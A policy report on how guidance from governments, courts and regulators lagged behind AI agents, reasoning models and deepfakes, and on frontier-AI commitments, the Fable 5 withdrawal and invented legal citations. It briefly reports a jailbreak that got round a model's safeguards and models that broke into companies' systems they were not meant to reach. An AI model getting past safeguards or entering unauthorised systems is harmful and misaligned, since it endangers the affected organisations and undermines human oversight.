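On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a feature called computer use, which lets its Claude model look at screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to American subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. In July 2025 it added similar abilities to ChatGPT. The table counts time from Anthropic's release.

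| Document | Naming lag | Rule lag |
|---|---|---|
| British government's Playbook and *AI Insights* papers | 4 months (February 2025) | Between 6 and 17 months (April 2025 to March 2026) |
| English judges' guidance | 6 months (April 2025) | No rule by October 2026, after 23 months |
| Singapore's agent framework | 15 months (January 2026) | 15 months |
| State Bar of California's practical guidance | 19 months (May 2026) | 19 months |
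| Australia's agent addendum | 19 months (June 2026) | 19 months |

Public bodies that mentioned AI agents early added a passage or a glossary entry to a general document, which takes little work. Singapore and Australia wrote separate documents about agents, so their readers waited longer but got the rules at the same time as the definition. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced the Australian addendum on 4 June. One of its eight new statements requires agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from AI agents.

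The British rules lagged by between six and 17 months, but the evidence is too incomplete to give an exact figure. In April 2025, the UK Government warned in the original version of *AI Insights Integrated Agents* that agents which users set up themselves "demand careful consideration in their design". The lag was six months if the safeguards on written approval and an inventory also date from then, and longer if the government added them later.

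The guidance for English judges is the clearest example of how little merely mentioning agents can achieve. In December 2023, ten months before Anthropic's release, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary noted in its definition of generative AI that some tools "are designed to take actions". It added a definition of agents in April 2025, but no instructions about them. The position statement of October 2026 indirectly rules out agents that browse the web, because it requires approved tools to have web access switched off. But a judge using an approved agent to sort and answer email would still not know which actions need the judge's approval.

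Guidance can also cover a technology without naming it. The testing rules in the US budget office's April 2025 memo apply to agents but don't mention them. The memo would look worse than the English glossary if we compared only how long each issuer took to name agents, although it gave readers more to act on.

A long lag matters less if the early products hardly worked. On OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, Claude completed 14.9% from screenshots in October 2024, compared with about 72% for people. The model behind Operator reached 38.1% in January 2025. On a corrected version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level in February 2026 with 72.7%. Singapore published its framework within weeks of that result, so it had no lag if the lag is measured from when agents became about as good as people at this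 kind of work.

That partly justifies waiting. But an unreliable agent can still delete a file or send a confidential document to the wrong person, and rules that limit its permissions are most useful while it makes many mistakes. Writing such rules also doesn't require much knowledge of how good agents will become. The British government could have advised staff in February 2025 to give an agent access only to the accounts its task requires, because the same advice has long applied to human contractors.

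Officials from several countries think they are behind. A new working group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026) that AI capabilities "are developing faster than the governance arrangements" needed to keep them safe. AI that could operate a computer had appeared 23 months earlier, and the group was just starting to work out what governing with agents should look like in practice.

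### Reasoning models and "convincing" analysis

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, to paying ChatGPT users on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a free rival, R1, on 20 January 2025, and on 31 January OpenAI let people without a subscription use o3-mini. On 7 August 2025 GPT-5 became the default model for all ChatGPT users, with automatic switching to longer reasoning when a question needs it.

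The UK government's AI Playbook, published ten days after OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini, stated that AI systems "currently lack reasoning". In a later passage, the government conceded that some "can give the appearance of reasoning" but are "in no way sentient". Reasoning and sentience are different subjects. A department choosing software needs to know whether it can find the flaw in a contract, which doesn't depend on whether it is conscious. The government was still adding pages to complement the Playbook in July 2026, so the statement about reasoning had been wrong for at least 17 months.

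It is harder to tell whether the English judges' guidance lagged. It has said since December 2023 that current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning", which became false only if chatbots began to produce such analysis. "Convincing" is ambiguous, but the judiciary warns elsewhere of text that only seems persuasive, so the word presumably means analysis that holds up under a judge's close examination.

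On that reading, the sentence was fair when the judiciary wrote it. *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi and colleagues, 2023) reported that the original ChatGPT averaged a C+ on four exams at the University of Minnesota. In October 2023 the London law firm Linklaters put 50 questions on ten areas of English law to several models. Its senior lawyers marked the answers out of ten, with five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity, and the best model scored 4.4.

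Linklaters repeated the exercise in February 2025, and o1 scored 6.4. The firm still advised against using these models for English legal advice without expert supervision, but thought they were becoming useful for a first draft or as a cross-check. This is the most relevant evidence on the April 2025 edition, because it concerns English law and came out two months earlier. The score does not clearly refute the judiciary's claim, but it is a large improvement on the answers available when the judiciary first wrote that sentence.

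A randomised trial published the next month gave stronger evidence. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students complete six legal tasks using no AI, o1-preview or the legal research tool Vincent AI, assigned at random. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work, which GPT-4 had hardly done in earlier research, and o1-preview also deepened their analysis. The trial measured students working with a model, so it cannot show how good the model's unaided answers were.

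OpenAI released o3, a much stronger reasoning model, on 16 April 2025, two days after the date on the judiciary's second edition. *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s* (Blair-Stanek and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3's grades on eight University of Maryland final exams ranged from A+ to B. An exam question supplies clear facts and often signals which rules matter, whereas the parties in a trial usually disagree about the facts. Even so, the grades were well above the C+ average of two years before.

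By the time of the third edition, the testing company Vals AI had also compared AI products directly with practising lawyers. In October 2025 it published results for 200 research questions on American law, which it had put to ChatGPT, three specialised legal products and a group of lawyers working without AI. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products scored higher than ChatGPT on the quality of their sources. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which run the largest legal databases, did not take part.

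*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5's judicial reasoning with an experiment that other researchers had run on 61 American federal judges, who had to decide which state's law governed a road accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. This shows that a public chatbot's model could apply law to facts correctly in a problem that divided judges. It does not prove that GPT-5 would make the better judge, because judges sometimes depart from the strict rule when they think it produces an unfair result.

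How long the guidance was wrong depends on which model the count starts from. If it starts from o1-preview, the error had lasted almost 25 months by October 2026, when the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary confirmed that the 2025 text was its latest. If it starts from August 2025, when GPT-5 reached everyone, the error had lasted 14 months. The later start seems fairer, because the sentence is about public chatbots in general and most people used the free ones. By either count, the claim was already false when the October 2025 edition repeated it.

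The mistake could mislead judges. A judge who believes that chatbots cannot reason convincingly may take a well-argued submission as evidence that a person wrote it, and so not ask how the litigant checked the citations. Another judge may try a current model, find it impressive, and start to doubt the other warnings on the same page, most of which are still sound.

### Which cautions still hold

Models that reason better still invent things. In April 2025, OpenAI tested its models on factual questions about people, without web search. The newer o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions, twice the rate of o1. In the trial with law students, work done with o1-preview contained more invented material than work done without AI. Work done with Vincent AI, which retrieves real documents before answering, contained about as little as work done without AI.

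Courts have also continued to receive false citations. EIN reported in autumn 2025 that a barrister had misled an immigration tribunal by citing a Court of Appeal judgment that ChatGPT had made up. The models on sale by then were far better at legal argument than the one that wrote the fake cases in *Mata*, but the barrister made the same mistake as the lawyers in that case.

The Maryland exams give some support to the judiciary's warning about outdated law. o3 lost marks in administrative law because its training data ended before the US Supreme Court overturned a leading precedent in June 2024. A model that searches the web could have found the ruling, whereas one that was only better at reasoning might have built an excellent argument on the overturned precedent.

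There is less evidence on the warning that chatbots lean towards American law. Most of the good results come from American questions, and the one English test mentioned here gave a lower score, though its questions and marking were different. An English judge therefore has reason to be more careful than the headline figures alone would justify.

The instruction to check everything becomes harder to follow as models' reasoning improves, because readers can miss a false premise in a careful argument that they would notice in a clumsy one. The judiciary could warn of this without describing any particular generation of chatbots, for example by saying that a model's analysis may be persuasive but wrong.

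### Early warnings about deepfakes

Guidance sometimes came early. In December 2023 the English judiciary warned judges that people were using AI to produce fake text, images and video, and told them to be aware of the challenges posed by deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's face or voice. Face-swapped videos had existed since 2017, but making a convincing one took some skill. Seventeen months after the warning, in May 2025, Google released Veo 3, which generates short, realistic videos with matching speech from a written description.

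The warning reminded judges that courts have always dealt with forgeries, but it did not tell them whether to ask for the original file, when to call an expert or which side has to prove its case. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary kept the paragraph unchanged in both 2025 editions, although fakes had become much cheaper to make by the second.

More practical help came from two bench cards, short reference sheets for judges, which Thomson Reuters says its research institute produced in partnership with the National Center for State Courts. They contain structured questions about where evidence came from, who has handled it and whether anyone could have altered it. A judge shown a clip from a doorbell camera could ask who exported it, whether the original recording still exists, and whether an app has sharpened the picture.

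On 20 October 2026, Canada's judges received checklists on AI evidence, in guidance separate from the new edition of their AI guidelines. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the checklists cover "acknowledged, unacknowledged, and indirect AI evidence". Acknowledged evidence might be an animation that a party says it made with AI, while unacknowledged evidence might be an AI-generated video presented as genuine. The guidance came 34 months after the English warning and 17 months after the release of Veo 3.

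Advice to check a file's history should stay useful longer than advice on how to spot a fake. In September 2025 a Californian judge, Victoria Kolakowski, threw out a housing case after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness. The witness's face was blurred, the voice was flat and the expressions repeated. Better software removes all of those flaws, but it cannot provide a real camera that recorded the video or a person who was there at the time.

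American reformers have gone further and proposed changing the rules of evidence. NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025), from an association of presiding judges and court managers, describes a proposal by Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, an expert on electronic evidence. It would place burdens on the party challenging an item, the party offering it and the court, so that juries see fewer fakes. The proposal was one of several under consideration, and some experts thought the existing rules were sufficient. NAPCO also suggested that new rules might be of little use because deepfake technology changes so quickly. That objection is much weaker against a rule about who has to prove what than against one that describes the technology.

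Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report exploring scenarios for how people might adopt AI agents, to accompany its work on a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The scenarios may help its staff write a better code, but a company deciding today whether an agent may read its customers' messages still has to rely on the general law and older guidance.

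### How far to trust these figures

The documents in the table are a sample chosen from issuers that publish in English, revise fairly often and attract commentators who compare editions. Many public bodies have never revised their AI guidance, or have never written any, and including them would lengthen the average lag. Including unpublished guidance could lengthen the average or shorten it, since a department may have told its staff not to use agents long before any public document mentioned them.

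The starting date affects the lag even more. In spring 2023, ChatGPT could already use plugins to search for flights or prepare a grocery order, and hobbyists were running Auto-GPT, which let a language model pursue a goal through a series of steps. If those count as agents, the Playbook's naming lag grows from four months to almost two years. If the starting date is instead July 2025, when OpenAI put an agent into ChatGPT, the Playbook was five months early. October 2024 is defensible because computer use was the first such product from a leading company that could operate ordinary software, but the order of the rows is more reliable than the number of months.

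Overwritten web pages are another source of error. One copy of the UK government's *AI Insights* page lists no updates after 22 April 2025, but a website that tracks changes to GOV.UK has a June copy that includes the paper on coding assistants. A researcher who saw only the April copy would wrongly conclude that the series had stopped.

The date of the English judges' third edition is uncertain, because one copy is dated 8 October 2025 and another 31 October. The 2026 position statement links to a file with a different number in its name from the 8 October copy, which suggests that the judiciary replaced the file, perhaps to correct the date. Depending on the copy, judges received the repeated sentence about reasoning 13 months after the release of o1-preview or closer to 14.

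## Voluntary rules for developers of the most capable models

Officials and lawyers usually get guidance on an AI product after it has gone on sale. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, know what a model can do weeks or months before the public does. Rules for these developers could therefore apply before a model with a dangerous ability is released. Since 2023, governments have mostly asked these companies to sign voluntary commitments.

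### Promises from 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the White House. They agreed to have staff and outsiders test new models before release for dangers such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, and copying themselves. They also agreed to protect a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run it, and to publish each model's abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, according to a White House fact sheet reproduced on Longterm Wiki.

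The commitments covered models more powerful than any then on sale, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Small, cheap models have since surpassed those two, so the commitments, read literally, now cover far more than the most capable models.

The companies meant their promises to last until regulation covered the same issues. Some of that regulation came three months later, when Joe Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2023) required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to the government and share their safety test results. Technology groups threatened to challenge the order in court, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the requirement that had begun to replace the promises.

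In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories came from several countries and included China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to decide in advance what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish its method before the next summit, in France in February 2025, but several missed the deadline.

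Under the 2023 White House commitments, companies had not promised to do anything in particular if a model's test results were bad. The Seoul text added a point at which they would stop, but each company set its own thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks of this kind.

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, then drafted advice on how to do the testing. Its first draft, published in July 2024 on the deadline in Biden's order, covered the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could also help with serious attacks. It advised developers to anticipate misuse, guard against theft of the model, measure the risk before release and monitor it afterwards. After public comments, the institute published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. The second draft had detailed appendices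 on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and more advice for companies that supply or build on a model.

The second draft also gave more weight to marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that explains a well-known software flaw adds little risk if a search engine or an older model explains it just as well. The dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026 also centred on marginal risk.

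### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code describes one way to meet mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, must also assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents. A company that refuses to sign still has to satisfy the Commission by some other means. The Act provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

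The code's chapter on safety and security adopts much of the Seoul approach. A signatory must write a framework, set levels of acceptable risk and report to the EU's AI Office on each model. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. It can still choose its own thresholds, but now must justify them to a regulator.

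Independent experts drafted the code over about nine months, publishing three drafts and taking comments from hundreds of participants. They finished more than two months after the Act's deadline. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

California turned part of the Seoul promise into law more directly. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill requiring the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with civil penalties for breaches.

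### Mythos and the June order

Although no law required it to, Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to selected organisations, such as technology companies and banks, so that they could repair their systems first. By early June it was adding another 150 organisations, Fortune (2026) reported.

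The Trump administration spent its first year removing rules on AI. Mythos then alarmed the intelligence agencies, and within weeks officials had changed how they talked about AI. On 5 May the government announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate new models before release. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, called Mythos the immediate catalyst.

Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, met resistance from the industry and from colleagues when he suggested licensing AI models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Trump pulled a draft order on 21 May, reportedly because he thought it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter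 (2026). The draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days. The final version, which Trump signed on 2 June, cut this to 30 days, a compromise with companies that had lobbied for a shorter period, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with three parts:

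- Officials would write a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers of covered models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer would choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

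The order uses hacking ability as its only threshold. A model that was exceptionally helpful to someone designing a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at cyberattacks, although the companies had promised in 2023 to test for both. An ability test should stay useful longer than a list of products or a count of computing operations, because it can still identify a capable small model that was trained efficiently. But when the test is unpublished, developers can't be sure whether the process applies to them until they ask.

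Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Some critics thought that was its main weakness. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order outlined a workable system but should have made it compulsory.

### From launch to withdrawal in three days

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June it received a letter requiring it to stop any foreign national from using either model, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the letter came ten days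 after the order.

The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

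This was an argument about marginal risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes later tests by the company, which found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from those results, though it also reported that the government's own testers considered its safeguards extremely strong. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't compare the evidence on each side.

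The legal basis is also unclear. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an "export", because these rules have not traditionally covered online software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to such software.

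Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute.

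On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new filter against the reported jailbreak. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, rapid reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common voluntary standard. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of the four proposed criteria is how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow.

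### OpenAI's limited launch and a secret framework

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would initially offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. But the company objected to making such a process "the long-term default", the risk consultancy RANE (2026) reported. OpenAI launched the models broadly after the administration's go-ahead in early July.

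Within weeks the administration was also choosing which organisations could use new frontier models early, a decision developers had previously made themselves, according to a CNBC report reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Officials showed the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August, three days after the order's 60 days had run out. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it, Fortune (2026) reported. A coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release the text in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), and it was still secret in mid-October. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation.)

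Some secrecy makes sense, because a published list of hacking tests would help a developer train a model to do badly on them, and might help attackers too. But Tech Policy Press, an online publication, pointed out that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a rough threshold, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. The decision also means that, as with the Scottish Government's unpublished advice on chatbots, nobody outside the process will be able to tell what officials changed if they revise the framework.

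### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to technical safeguards, an internal team to monitor safety, independent audits, and board oversight for their frontier models. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the safeguards include protection against models entering systems they were not meant to reach, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety.

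The controls were voluntary but "morally binding", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Basu summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The accord left room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

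The original text had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced a timetable for the six signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
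| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The accord's main addition to the earlier American promises is audits. Those promises involved outside testers, but nobody checked whether a company had done what it said. The timetable sets no date for auditors to finish, and companies will hire them a month before they have to settle the standards. At least in the first year, an AI auditor may have only the client's own standards to go by, rather than published rules like those accountants use.

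### Is this licensing?

In October Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described these arrangements in the legal publication Lawfare as a "de facto" licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) writes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

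Conner had made the argument at more length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government now decides what standard a new model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, and that together these decisions amount to a licence. The export controls made the arrangement compulsory in practice, because every other developer had seen what could happen to a company that refused a request. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted such a request.

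Conner also worries that, without published rules, a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give early access to one political party and not the other. He wants Congress to create a limited power to restrict models temporarily, with disclosure and court review.

People with different politics reached much the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the site of the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules.

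The government describes its actions differently. Trump expressly disclaimed licensing in the June order, and officials still call the framework voluntary. When CNBC asked about the new limits on access, a White House official said the government does not approve AI releases by private companies. The government says the export controls were a separate measure, taken on national security grounds after Anthropic refused to act, and they lasted less than three weeks.

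Much of this is literally true. The disclaimer applies only to the section of the order that sets up the framework, and the Commerce Department's powers come from a 2018 export control statute. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order without a statute behind it, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. That is a good reason to doubt that the framework itself compels anyone, but it doesn't rebut Conner's point that companies will join a voluntary scheme if the alternative is a letter from another department.

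The evidence for his reading is strongest for GPT-5.6, which its developer delayed at the government's request and released after officials agreed. It is weaker for Fable 5, which the government allowed onto the market and then recalled. An ordinary licensing authority would have objected before the launch, especially as Anthropic had worked with officials for weeks on testing the safeguards.

"Licensing" may also be too generous a description, because frontier developers face much of the constraint of a licence without the certainty it normally brings. A drug company applying for a licence knows what evidence to submit and roughly how long a decision will take, and can appeal against a refusal. The framework gives frontier developers a review period of up to 30 days, but no public standard and no appeal.

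### What set off each step

| Step | Main trigger | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | New capability: ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | 4 months after GPT-4 |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Scheduled summit | Date fixed in advance |
| NIST's drafts, July 2024 and January 2025 | A deadline in Biden's order, then public comments | On the deadline, then 6 months later |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | A deadline in the AI Act | More than 2 months late |
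| Testing agreements, May 2026 | New capability: Mythos | About 4 weeks after Anthropic's announcement |
| June order, 2026 | New capability: Mythos | About 8 weeks after the announcement |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Incident: a reported jailbreak | 3 days after launch |
| Accord, September 2026 | Probably incidents, along with political pressure | About 2 months after the first disclosures |

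Politics affected most of these steps, even those it did not start. Mythos prompted the June order, but competition with China and industry lobbying explain why the review lasts 30 days rather than 90. Anthropic's relationship with the administration may also have influenced the response to the jailbreak. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities.

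The accord's trigger is the least certain. During the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems, and the accord's promise about unintended access closely matches those incidents. Trump and the executives also had a political reason to act, because public demands for stricter rules were growing.

The response to Mythos was much faster than the guidance on AI agents, which took 15 months or more to reach most of the readers discussed earlier. The June order came a week before Fable 5, the first model of that class on general sale, so by the usual measure there was no lag. The government could act that early only because Anthropic had held Mythos back and told people why. If Anthropic had released the model in April, or a less cautious company had built it first, attackers would already have been using it while the government wrote its order.

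Courts and ministries have occasionally moved as fast. Chief Justice Bell rewrote the New South Wales practice note in under ten weeks, and a British minister had a web page changed in about a week. In each case one person had the authority to act. The EU's code and the English proposals on court documents needed many people to agree, and took most of a year or longer.

Bell and Washington both moved quickly, but Bell published his first version, so lawyers who had never met him could object to its ban on private systems and get it changed before it took effect. In June 2026, only Anthropic and a few partners were in a position to argue with the government about Fable 5, and customers learned of the decision when the model stopped working.

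## Whether guidance is followed, and the case for relying on it

Revising guidance quickly does little good if people ignore it. Issuers have rarely checked whether people follow their guidance, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders who count court decisions, survey courts, watch government web pages or score companies against their promises.

### Counting invented citations

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of AI hallucinations in court documents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he wanted to know whether they were really a problem. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, with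 some exceptions for unconfirmed allegations.

The total was about 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The increase looks bad for the guidance. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite judges' standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

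But a rising total does not by itself show that guidance failed. The total depends on how many court documents people prepare with AI, what share of them contain an invented citation, how often somebody notices, and how often a judge then mentions it in a decision that Charlotin can find. Rules about checking mainly affect the share with invented citations. If people filed 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 1% contained an invented citation, there would be 100 such documents. If they filed 50,000 the next year and the share fell to 0.5%, there would be 250, even though the error rate had halved.

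AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the students who work at American law firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved as well. Charlotin gave four or five interviews a week in the database's first six months, and that publicity probably brought him more referrals.

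The quarterly count then fell during 2026, from 462 decisions in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November. The later figures will probably rise, because Charlotin often learns of a decision months afterwards. His November total includes 944 decisions from before 2026, about a third more than the 712 he had recorded in the last days of 2025.

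If the fall is real, it happened while more people were using AI, so the error rate must have dropped faster than the count. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. However, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that the rate of invented citations did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Both accounts could be true if lawyers now use products that search for real cases, or run a citation checker before filing. But GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so the comparison may not reflect the models people were using when the count fell.

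Sanctions may also have helped. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes courts imposing heavier sanctions after concluding that lighter ones had not deterred anyone, though it calls sanctions reactive and uneven. The Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Charlotin's figures cannot separate the effect of rules like this from the effect of better software.

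Other counts confirm that the problem is widespread but differ on its size. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases. The legal databases Lexis and Westlaw, which attach warnings to decisions that discuss suspect citations, had 889 and 797, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They came fairly close to Charlotin's number for federal courts but had far fewer state decisions, with 216 on Lexis and 152 on Westlaw, compared with Charlotin's count of about 340. All three counts omit fake citations that nobody caught or that a court dealt with without publishing a decision.

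Much of the guidance also never reaches the people making the mistakes. About 60% of Charlotin's American cases involved people without lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), compiled by the English barrister Matthew Lee, includes suspected and disputed cases. Lee provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to litigants representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms, but warns that these figures do not establish who makes errors more often. Among 114 American cases involving lawyers, Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or small. Much of that is to be expected because most American law firms are small, but a sole practitioner also has no colleague to check a brief or write an office policy on AI.

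A better test would take a random sample of filings, check every citation whether or not anyone had complained, and compare courts before and after they adopted a rule. Software can now do much of this checking. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers free tools that compare citations with court records.

### What Canadian courts reported

In April 2026 the magazine Canadian Lawyer sent a survey to Canada's 51 courts, and 21 replied. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Lawyer survey*, used public notices to fill some of the gaps. Together, these sources showed that 21 courts had guidance on AI for lawyers and litigants, though these were not the same 21 that replied. Eleven said their judges followed the national judicial council's guidelines, but only three had rules for law clerks, who do much of the research for judges.

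The survey is based on the courts' own accounts and mostly records which rules exist. The rules differ widely in age. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench still relies on a June 2023 direction that requires people to disclose how they used AI in preparing a document. British Columbia's Court of Appeal said that rapid development made it hard to write policy "relevant to current or future realities".

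The Superior Court of Quebec came closer to measuring what happens in practice. From December 2025 to March 2026, 22 judges, about 11% of its bench, volunteered to use nine AI agents built with Microsoft software. The court confined the agents to a set of legal codes and an internal manual on family law, and switched off web browsing. It recorded fewer than ten hallucinations in 893 sessions, or about 1%, not counting any that nobody noticed.

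Software settings enforced part of the court's policy, so judges could not forget to follow that part. The ban on using the tools to draft rulings depended on trust, and the court's framework has no formal disciplinary mechanism. Of the judges who responded to the court's questions, 63% reported using the tools for "drafting assistance". That may have meant letters and memos, but the category could also include parts of a judgment.

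### Australian transparency statements

Australian agencies must publish statements about how they use AI. An Australian National University tracker keeps dated copies and marks sentences that agencies have taken from a template or share with one another. It recorded three changes between 11 November 2025 and 1 May 2026 to the statement of the Digital Transformation Agency, which wrote the policy requiring the statements.

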